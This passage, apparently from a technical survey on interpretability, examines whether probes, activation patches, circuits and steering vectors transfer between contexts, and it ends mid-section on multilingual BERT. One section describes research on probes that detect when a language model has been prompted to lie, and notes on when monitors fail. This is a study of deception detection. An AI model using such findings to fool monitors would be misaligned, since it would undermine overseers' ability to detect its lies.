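Transfer from A to B can succeed while transfer from B to A fails. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. Five of their datasets contain ordinary questions and problems, and two contain only requests to count up or down. They compared each frozen probe with the best constant guess for the dataset it was tested on. Probes trained on ordinary text beat that guess in 29 of 44 cases, and probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found a milder asymmetry. Probes trained on long texts scored within 0.05 of native probes on short answers, while probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below native probes on long texts.

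Transfer can be one-way even when two contexts fully share a direction. Suppose a layer's third number records truth in both languages, with some noise, and its first number records truth without noise but only in English. A French probe has to use the third number, so it works in English too. An English probe relies mostly on the first number and does much worse in French. The French probe's success in English is evidence of a shared direction, while the English probe's failure in French shows only that English had an easier cue. Narrow datasets are likely to contain such cues. For instance, when a model counts to a known number, the number it has reached determines how much is left, so a probe trained to find the amount left can use the number reached instead.

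Some probes appear to fail in a second context only because their predictions are on the wrong scale. Merzouk and colleagues measured error in tokens, so a probe that ranked every answer correctly but predicted lengths ten times too short would have failed their test. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in probes for an image model that were moved between two visual styles. It measured R², the share of variance a prediction explains, which is 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The frozen probes had an R² of −58.8. After the researchers rescaled the output using half of the new images, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

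### Scores below chance

An AUROC of 0.2 means that negative cases in B usually score above positive ones. With enough examples, this is as informative as 0.8, because the direction is present in B but reversed, and flipping the probe's sign would give 0.8.

Kamiński and colleagues saw such reversals when they applied probes trained on single questions to conversations in which the user supplied the details of a task one at a time. In three of four models, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers. In most conversations, they indicated that the model had enough information one or two turns before it did.

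A reversed score more often means that the probe tracks some other property, which goes with the label in one context and against it in the other, than that the model represents the concept backwards, which is rare. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a clear example from datasets that Marks and Tegmark used to study truth. A classifier given only the text learned to judge statements that one number is larger than another. It then got every statement that one number is smaller than another wrong, because a pair of numbers that makes the first kind of statement true makes the second kind false. Marks and Tegmark's probe of a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7 per cent of the time on the same test, so it probably tracked the order of the numbers too.

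Correcting the sign requires labels from B. A monitor used in a new context without labels would simply be wrong.

### When only the threshold has moved

Suppose a probe gives false English statements a score of −1 and true ones +1, and gives false French statements 9 and true ones 11. With the threshold at zero, it classifies every French statement as true, so its accuracy on French is 50 per cent if half of the statements are actually true. Its AUROC on French is still 1, because every true French statement scores above every false one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them does not affect it.

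Ben-Ami and colleagues had this problem with the unfamiliar videos. At the original threshold, the frozen probe classified the model as having seen enough evidence in 99.3 per cent of cases and was right only 13.8 per cent of the time. After they reset the threshold using eight of the new videos, accuracy was 86.5 per cent. But even the best possible threshold beat always giving the same answer by less than three percentage points, so the AUROC of 0.748 is better evidence that the direction transferred.

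AUROC is the right score for the direction claim, but accuracy at the original threshold matters as much for a monitor that has to raise an alarm. The best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, when only the writing style of the medical questions changed (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*).

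### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A probe's score can also fall because the second context contains less information about the property. Garg proposes reading every score against two reference points. The floor is what simple inputs, chosen in advance, already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

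U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the method on small transformers whose reference points he could calculate exactly. Each transformer received the results of several simulated studies of one effect, with an estimate and a sampling variance for each study. The true effect also varied between studies, with a hidden variance τ² that the model had to infer from the scatter of the estimates. The probe's target was the log of the studies' total precision, Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), where σᵢ² is the sampling variance of study i. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the estimates.

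Garg then shifted the data so that sampling error dominated.

| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

On the original data, the share is (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78. After the shift, R² fell by more than a third, but the share rose slightly, to 0.82. With more sampling error, the scatter of the estimates is less informative about the hidden variation, so no method could have predicted the target as well as before. The fall in R² therefore does not show that the model's representation got worse.

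The model's own predictions got worse, however. On the original data, its error was within 3 per cent of the error of an ideal method that knows the hidden variation. After the shift, its error was about twice the ideal method's. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since the model has to infer what the ideal method knows. Still, the share of headroom measures only what a probe can read from the activations, so it can hold steady even if the model uses that information less well.

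### Published probes against a text-only floor

Garg also applied the method to four well-known claims about what language models represent. For most of them, the floor came from a classifier given only short strings of letters or words from the input. In the board game Othello, discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them, so the floor there came from a classifier that was given who had placed each disc but not any later changes of colour.

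| Property | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Othello discs, black or white (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello discs, own or opponent's (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish–English translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

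The results for New York could come from borough names and street numbers in the input, while those for the whole world mostly could not. The fourth study used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from chats. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and the text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98. The chats had been written to reveal these attributes, so the scores can't show whether the model forms a representation of its user.

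The truth result shows how to adapt the floor to a test of transfer. Garg trained the text classifier on the same dataset as the probe, then tested it unchanged on the second one. On the number comparisons used for training, wording alone gave an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score there shows little. On the translations, the classifier did no better than guessing, while the probe's accuracy was 0.97. On a second pair of datasets, the floor was 0.50 and the probe's accuracy was 0.96 for one model and 0.99 for another. Something other than wording must therefore carry over between datasets. It could be truth, but it could also be something else the model computes, such as how expected a statement is, which this floor would not include.

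Garg set the ceiling to 1 in these cases, which makes the shares too low if no method could score perfectly. A better text classifier would raise the floor, so the shares could also be too high. When a floor is far below chance, as with the reversed number comparisons, the formula doesn't apply, and readers should compare only the raw scores.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

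A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's score on the real task was weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could learn almost any labels.

Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning would help when transplanted into another run. Early states helped more often, so a probe could have done well by using position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they must have used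 more than position.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe itself contributed little. Random labels are easier to learn when activations clearly identify each word, so low selectivity can come from the model as well as the probe.

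A frozen probe cannot memorise labels from the second context, so testing it there removes much of the problem of memorisation. Memorisation can still raise the score if the same items appear in both contexts. For example, a probe that has memorised which English statements are true could sort their French translations by matching them to the English statements. Mishra and colleagues avoided this by testing the probe in each writing style only on medical facts that were not in its training data.

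### Shared templates

A probe can transfer perfectly because both contexts share a feature of the prompts that is unrelated to the concept. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe to detect when a small language model was lying, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the others.

As Nyoma warns, however, in every context the lies came from prompts that opened with an invitation to play a fiction game, and the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the fiction game would also have scored 1.0 in all six transfers, even though the subject changed between contexts.

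In a later test, Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC within a model family was 0.87, so the probes can't be relying only on the original template. But both games tell the model to mislead someone, and the probes may detect that instruction. The same doubt applies to a probe trained on English lies that scored 1.0 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the lies in length, which rules out length as the cue, but the instructions still differed.

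A better design uses each template for both labels. For example, half of the fiction games could ask for a true answer, and half of the direct questions could ask for a false one. A probe that relied only on the template would then score 0.5, even before being tested in a second context.

Even without confounds, the model might not use the direction, as with the unused copy in the second invented model. Nyoma's direction may also go unused, since adding it to honest runs produced no plausible lies in eight attempts.

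### When transfer fails

A probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence that two contexts have no direction in common. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes for made-up content did not transfer between tasks, and gave two possible reasons. Each probe might have learned quirks of its own dataset, or the tasks might share no signal.

Switching datasets usually changes several things at once, which may be one reason studies disagree about truth probes. Mishra and colleagues separated some of these changes. Their probes judged whether answers to medical questions were correct, with an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the original textbook style. AUROC fell by 0.03 on new medical specialties, 0.10 on new writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 on two other exam datasets. The 0.10 drop is about a third of the probes' margin over guessing, though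 Mishra and colleagues call the direction largely robust to style.

The researchers ruled out format, topic and style as causes of the largest drop, and suspect it came from the way the exam's wrong answers were written. The models may also have known fewer of the answers, which would have lowered any probe's score.

The method of training matters as well. A mean-difference probe takes its direction from the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Many other probes also divide by the variance along each direction, explicitly or in effect, which gives more weight to small but reliable differences. Suppose two independent directions separate true from false English statements. The averages differ by 2 along the first, with variance 1, and by 0.2 along the second, with variance 0.01. In French, the first direction is unchanged, while the second has variance 1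 and no difference between true and false. If the scores follow bell curves, the probes perform as follows:

| Probe | Weights | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 2 and 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Divided by variance | 2 and 20 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

The probe that does better in English almost fails in French, although the two languages share the direction that matters most. The example also suggests why a plain cosine between two probes can be a poor guide to transfer. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that a cosine weighted by the variation in the activations tracks transfer much better.

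Alpman and Altun saw a smaller version of this trade-off when they moved probes between language models. On questions about common misconceptions, the last step towards a mean-difference probe lowered AUROC from 0.93 to 0.87 in the original model and raised it from 0.81 to 0.82 in the new one. Mishra and colleagues found that, within single models, mean-difference probes outscored their standard probes by an average of 0.07 on clinical notes, the hardest style.

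A researcher should repeat the test with a mean-difference probe, and with a probe trained on several other contexts, before concluding that two contexts have separate directions. If both probes fail in the second context but a probe trained on that context succeeds, separate directions become the more likely explanation. Even then, the contexts could share a direction that the probes missed because their training data could be classified without it.

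## Testing whether the shared part is used

A probe can succeed in every context by reading a direction that no later layer uses, so showing that the model uses the shared part requires interventions. The most direct test is to take the concept's representation from context A and insert it in context B.

Suppose that A consists of multiple-choice questions and B of open-ended ones. The researcher runs the model on multiple-choice prompts that ask for opposites and saves the average output of one attention head. The next prompt is open-ended and has scrambled examples, such as "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", so nothing in it suggests that the answer is "Dirty". The researcher runs this prompt twice, once normally and once with the saved output in place of the head's own. This method is known as activation patching, and it measures

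effect = P(right answer with the saved output) − P(right answer without it)

Opiełka and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 70B in every direction between their three prompt formats. The table shows the average effect of the most influential head.

| Taken from | Inserted in | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 |
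| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

The relations seem to carry over from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended ones but not in the other direction. But the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, and a single head may have little influence on which letter the model chooses, even when the head's output comes from another multiple-choice prompt. An effect of 0.02 could therefore mean that the relation failed to transfer, or it could be close to the largest effect any single head can have in that format.

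### Normalising the effect

The ceiling for an inserted concept is the effect of the same swap within B, using an activation from other prompts in B. The researcher also needs to know what happens when the inserted vector has nothing to do with the concept. A random vector of the same length shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the answer. A vector for an unrelated concept, such as "plural", is a stricter control if it comes from A's prompts too. It contains whatever those prompts have in common, such as a tendency to continue a pattern, and this alone might help the model in B. The normalised effect is

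(effect from A − effect of unrelated concept) / (effect from within B − effect of unrelated concept)

Suppose the "opposite" vector from multiple-choice prompts raises the probability of the right open-ended answer by 0.30, while a random vector raises it by 0.01 and the "plural" vector by 0.06. If the "opposite" vector from other open-ended prompts raises it by 0.46, subtracting the "plural" effect from both gives a normalised effect of (0.30 − 0.06)/(0.46 − 0.06), or 0.60. If the vector from other open-ended prompts raises it by only 0.32, the normalised effect is 0.24/0.26, or 0.92. When that vector raises the probability barely more than the control does, the ratio becomes unstable, and the researcher should report only the raw effects.

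An intervention is more convincing when it produces a specific new answer. If a researcher inserts "synonym" in a prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", the model should answer "little", which general damage to the model would rarely produce. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and its success rate over many prompts is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Deleting the component that represents a concept tests whether the model needs that component. This test can understate the component's role because models sometimes have backup components that take over when others fail. Inserting the concept can overstate that role by supplying a signal the model normally gets from elsewhere. A strong causal claim therefore needs both tests.

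### Circuits

Researchers can also use interventions to compare everything a model uses for two tasks. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. The components, or nodes, are usually attention heads and blocks of neurons, and the connections, or edges, carry the output of one node to a later one. Even GPT-2 small, an early language model, has 32,491 edges, so researchers usually estimate each edge's importance from gradients and keep the highest-scoring ones.

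Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tested circuits with pairs of prompts. For verb agreement, one prompt begins "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and its corrupted partner begins "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". The model runs on the first prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries the activation it would have on the second. Performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. The circuit's faithfulness is

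F = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is performance with only the circuit intact, b is the whole model's performance on the first prompt, and b′ is its performance on the corrupted one, still scored for plural verbs. If b is 0.8, b′ is −0.7 and m is 0.5, then F is 1.2/1.5, or 0.80. A circuit with a score of 0 contributes nothing, and one with a score of 1 reproduces the model's full performance. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

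To measure cross-task faithfulness, researchers find the circuit for task A and keep only its edges intact while the model performs task B. Hanna and colleagues did this for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, using for each task the smallest circuit they found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They compared the results with the overlap fraction (IoU) of the two circuits' nodes and edges.

Across pairs of tasks, cross-task faithfulness correlated strongly with both node overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83). But much of this correlation came from the extremes, where circuits that share almost nothing fail at each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Overlap predicted faithfulness poorly in the middle range. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a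 faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Two circuits for comparing numbers, one in prices and one in sequences, had a similar node overlap of 0.64, but each performed the other's task well.

IoU can't detect a one-way relation, because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was much larger than the others, so it probably contained more of what the country task needed. IoU also weights every edge equally, although a few edges matter far more than the rest. For verb agreement, one search method scored the edge from the input to the first block of neurons too low, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods' circuits worked with fewer edges.

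### Why components overlap more than connections

In the same study, almost every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15. One reason is that two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. Suppose task A uses the edges from head 1 to head 3 and from head 2 to head 4, while task B uses the edges from head 1 to head 4 and from head 2 to head 3. Both tasks use the same four heads but share no edges, so the node overlap is 1 and the edge overlap is 0.

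Chance also raises node overlap, because circuits contain a larger fraction of a model's nodes than of its edges. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied larger models in a later paper, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, and found that circuits built from whole nodes included about 25 per cent of the model on average. Two random circuits of that size would share a quarter of their nodes, which gives an IoU of 0.14. Circuits built from edges included between 0.7 and 3 per cent of the model, and two random circuits at 2 per cent would have an IoU of 0.01.

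Even this understates the chance level for real circuits. Every circuit in the 2025 study included all of the model's blocks of neurons. Like dictionary features that are active on almost any text, these blocks raise the overlap between any two tasks. Almost all the edge overlaps were significantly higher than those of random circuits, but the overlap between unrelated tasks is a better baseline for claims about a shared concept.

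### Language, reasoning and arithmetic

The 2025 study tested whether models separate knowledge of language from abilities that language merely expresses, as some neuroscientists believe the brain does. It compared five formal tasks, such as verb agreement and plurals of invented words, with five functional ones, such as tracking which box holds an object. The researchers found circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters.

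| Pair of tasks | Median edge IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

The circuits for two formal tasks overlap only slightly more than the circuits for a formal and a functional task. Cross-task faithfulness separates the two groups more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster, which they see as evidence for some shared formal mechanisms. But a typical formal circuit recovers only 11 per cent of the performance on another formal task, so most of what each task needs is specific to it.

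Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, asked five models to work out sums such as 2 * 1 + 3, written either in digits or in words ("two times one plus three"). In their main test, each circuit contained the top 2.5 per cent of edges. The digit and word circuits overlapped more than circuits for different tasks, which generally overlapped little. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits on sums in digits.

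| Model | Digit circuit | Word circuit | Verb-agreement circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The word circuit does nearly as well as the digit circuit on sums in digits in every model except Gemma, which gets only 41 per cent of sums in words right. The last column gives a chance level, since verb agreement has nothing to do with sums. If we subtract it from both scores, the word circuit in Llama retains (0.52 − 0.23) / (0.58 − 0.23), or 83 per cent, of the digit circuit's advantage. The digit circuit also does nearly as well as the word circuit on sums in words, with a faithfulness of 0.48 compared with 0.51 in Llama.

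Unrelated circuits score much higher on some tasks. One task asked which part of a sum to calculate first. In Llama, that task's own circuit scored 0.51 and the unrelated verb-agreement circuit scored 0.40, so a score of 0.40 from any other circuit would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A circuit's score on its own task matters just as much. The verb-agreement circuit had a faithfulness of 1.60 on its own task in Llama, so the pronoun circuit's 0.94 on that task is less complete than it sounds.

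Circuit size affects both measures. If two circuits contain every edge in the model, their IoU and their faithfulness are both 1. Kisako and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen3 8B with the top 5 per cent of edges, and again with the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task. Arithmetic and language stayed broadly separate each time. But circuits for spelling out a sum without solving it transferred less well at their smallest sufficient size. With 2.5 per cent of edges, the spelling circuit had scored 0.48 on solving sums, compared with 0.60 for the digit circuit, probably because the fixed size included edges that spelling doesn't need. Researchers should therefore report both measures at several circuit sizes.

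Cross-task faithfulness transfers a list of edges from one task to another, but not the activations that travel along them. Two tasks could use the same edges to carry completely different vectors. High cross-task faithfulness therefore supports the causal claim about components, but the direction claim needs a separate test.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues found such a case, in which the same heads carry different vectors. They tested seven relations (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural), with 50 prompts for each relation in each of the three formats. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

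The study built two kinds of vector, each by summing the outputs of selected attention heads. For a function vector, the researchers selected the heads with the largest effects in activation patching. To select heads for a concept vector, they computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They then calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a list that contained 1 for pairs with the same relation and 0 for all others, and selected the heads with the highest correlations.

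Function vectors grouped prompts mainly by format. In Llama 70B, vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Multiple-choice prompts still formed their own group when the model had to answer with a word, so letter answers don't fully explain the right angle, mentioned earlier, between open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation. Different heads for each format don't explain it either, because three heads ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and their outputs were also nearly orthogonal between question types.

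Concept vectors grouped prompts by relation across all three formats. They still retained some information about format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 between prompts of the same question type.

The top heads in the two rankings were almost entirely different, but longer lists overlapped more. The table shows how many heads appeared in both lists. The last column is the overlap expected between two random lists of 100, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

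| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100 by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Chance would also produce an overlap of zero in the top five, so this result doesn't show that the model keeps the two roles separate. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times the chance level. The most important heads for each role are different, but heads that score fairly high on one measure are more likely than average to score high on the other.

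*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, checked whether patching in only one format had biased the choice of function-vector heads. Rankings based on English antonym prompts alone and rankings based on all three formats shared 89 of their top 100 heads. In the later study, patching between formats also kept selecting function-vector heads and never selected a top concept-vector head.

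### Steering with the two vectors

The mixed prompts in the steering tests contained three examples of one relation and two of English-to-French translation, and the models tended to continue by translating. The researchers added a vector for the first relation to the last token's activation and measured how much this changed the probability of that relation's answer.

The results broadly followed the earlier "salty" example. Function vectors had the larger effect when they came from open-ended English prompts, like the test prompts, but often lost that effect when they came from other formats. Concept vectors usually had a smaller but steadier effect.

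In one further test, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did. Function vectors therefore seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language" along with the relation. In another test, the mixed prompts were in Spanish, and concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms. Concept vectors seem to supply only the relation, while the rest of the prompt determines the language.

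In the 2025 study, the researchers found no format-independent concept vectors for "previous" and "next". Prompts for these relations grouped instead by familiar lists, such as weekdays, or by whether the items were words or letters.

### Is the concept abstract?

Function vectors suggest that the answer is no, and concept vectors suggest that it is yes. The results differ because the researchers chose the heads in different ways. For function vectors, they used activation patching to find heads that raise the probability of the right token. Depending on the format, that token could be "sweet", the start of a French word or a letter, so a head that helps to produce it is likely to have different outputs in each format. For concept vectors, they chose heads that have the same output in every format, and such an output can't specify which token comes next. Each method therefore tends to miss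 the heads that the other selects.

A head's outputs for two formats can share a part even if their cosine similarity is low. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared concept would show up in the cosine similarity between formats, and they describe function vectors as less abstract, representing something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". But suppose a head's output is the sum of a part for "antonym", of length 1, and a part for the format, of length 3. If the "antonym" part and the two format parts are all at right angles to each other, the outputs for the two formats have a cosine of only 1/10, although the "antonym" part is identical in both.

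Patching in a head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended English answer by up to 0.23. This would be surprising if the output contained only information specific to multiple choice, so the causal heads seem to pass on some information that works across formats, even though most of their output depends on the format.

It is less certain that the model normally uses its concept vectors. They had little effect on prompts without examples, and in the 2025 study they could indicate the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. Opiełka and colleagues propose two explanations. The concept-vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which then produce the answer, or they might form a backup that the model rarely needs. To distinguish between them, a researcher could replace the outputs of the concept-vector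 heads with outputs from prompts about another relation. If the outputs of the function-vector heads changed to match, that would support the first explanation.

### Interventions that are too strong

A model may respond to an inserted vector that is far stronger than anything in its ordinary activations. Opiełka and colleagues tried multiplying their vectors by 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The best strength was 10 for three models and 15, the highest they tried, for the fourth. In the 2025 study, concept vectors worked best at ten times their natural strength, while function vectors worked best unscaled. As with the amplified synonym features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such tests are weak evidence of how much the later layers rely on the concept in ordinary prompts. Opiełka and colleagues' patching tests are better evidence because they used unscaled outputs.

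Hanna and colleagues warn that deleting an activation by setting it to zero can disrupt a model even if the activation carries nothing relevant to the task, because real activations are rarely zero. Some neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and zeroing those can damage almost any ability. The researchers prefer to replace an activation with one from a different real prompt. For steering, a researcher can report the effect at several strengths and mark the range of strengths found in ordinary prompts. If activations normally lie between −2 and 2 along a direction, an effect that appears only at 12 is weak evidence of how the model works.

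Even swapping activations between real prompts can create a combination that the model would never produce. Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can work through a dormant direction, which is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output when someone changes it. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not inherently a problem. That seems right if the goal is to control the model, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the model itself uses the concept in both contexts.

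### Maps that can match almost anything

In some studies, researchers train a mathematical map to find the concept in the activations before they swap it. The map transforms an activation into a new set of numbers, one or more of which should represent the concept. The researchers exchange the concept's numbers between two prompts, reverse the transformation and let the model continue. Training adjusts the map until the model's answers change as the researchers' hypothesis predicts. This approach is part of causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

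*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that nearly any algorithm matches any network that solves the task if there is no limit on the map. The proof mainly assumes that every input has its own activation and that every answer is reachable from some activation. A sufficiently complex map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the two inputs from their activations and picking an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

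The researchers also matched algorithms to networks that could not solve the task. In one task, a language model reads about two people and has to name the one who receives an object. The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, the researchers reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent in models with random weights, so a perfect score can come entirely from the map. They also matched the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that had never learned the task.

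The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists for known inputs, which the researchers call a form of extreme overfitting. A map they tested failed on names it had not seen in training. Linear maps were much less flexible, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own ability, though it was sometimes higher. This supports restricting the map, but the right restriction depends on how models store concepts, which is part of what researchers want to find out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. It adds that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that used a non-linear representation of this kind. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks through linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, so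 the map cannot amplify a weak signal.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", but later layers don't use it. The second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The activation is (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". A map could treat the diagonal direction (1, 1) as a single feature. If a researcher gives "the man" the value that "the woman" has along this diagonal, both numbers rise by 2 and the activation becomes (0, 1). The model now chooses "are", so gender appears to determine the verb even though later layers don't use it.

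The study calls such combinations parasite features and found them in real language models on verb agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. A map trained between two contexts could introduce the same error by joining a direction the model doesn't use in one context to a direction that affects the answer in the other.

Model stitching, a method for comparing two networks, has a similar weakness. Researchers connect the early layers of a source network to the later layers of a receiver through a trained map. They then score the combined network relative to the receiver's own performance (*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, 2024). If the receiver recognises birds by their shape and the source recognises them by the sky behind them, the map could turn "sky" into the receiver's signal for "bird". The combined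 network would then do well even though the two networks use different cues. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites work by Smith and colleagues in which stitching could not reliably distinguish networks that used different cues. It proposes testing compatibility in both directions, but evaluates this test only on image classifiers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights to measure how much the map learns by itself.

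Within a single model, a researcher can often avoid the problem by putting an activation from A directly into the same layer in B, without a trained map. If this direct swap fails but a trained map succeeds, the contexts may arrange their inputs in similar ways, but the result doesn't support a shared direction. A researcher who does train a map should test it on words and concepts outside its training data, and train a second map on a copy of the model with random weights. If the first map had an interchange intervention accuracy of 95 per cent and the second had 90 per cent, nearly all of the apparent match could come from the maps.

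## Case: concepts shared between languages

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether multilingual models represent a sentence and its translation in the same way, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The disagreement began with multilingual BERT, a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles in about 100 languages. After further training on labelled English sentences, the model could perform tasks such as identifying parts of speech in languages where it had seen no labels. One possible explanation was that it had learned an interlingua, a single internal code for meaning that all its languages share.

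### Opposite results from multilingual BERT

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, argued that BERT had not learned a representation shared between languages. They gave BERT 15,000 examples in each of 28 languages. BERT adds a special token at the start of every input that serves as a summary of the text. At each layer, they compared the summary tokens of translations using PWCCA, the version of CCA that gives less weight to minor directions. The similarity was highest near the input and fell with depth until the final layer. When they grouped the languages by their similarity at layer 6, the result closely resembled linguists' family tree of the languages.

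Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) found almost the opposite in *First Align, then Predict*. They averaged each sentence's token activations and compared translations using CKA. CKA between English and Russian rose to 0.78 at layer 5 and then fell.

They also had evidence that didn't depend on a similarity score. Before training BERT to parse English sentences, they replaced the weights of some layers with random numbers. Randomising layers 1 and 2 lowered the score on English by only 1.0 point, but lowered the average score on other languages by 15.8 points, from 53.2. Randomising the last two layers lowered the English score by 0.1 and raised the others by 1.0. To check whether the early layers help with any unfamiliar text, they repeated the test on English literature and on French translations. Randomising the first two layers lowered the score by 0.9 points on the literature and 5.8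 on the French. The early layers therefore do something that matters mainly for transfer between languages.

The two studies used different measures and different sentence representations. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, tried every combination of these on the same data. The table shows how the similarity of translations changed from the early layers to the middle ones.

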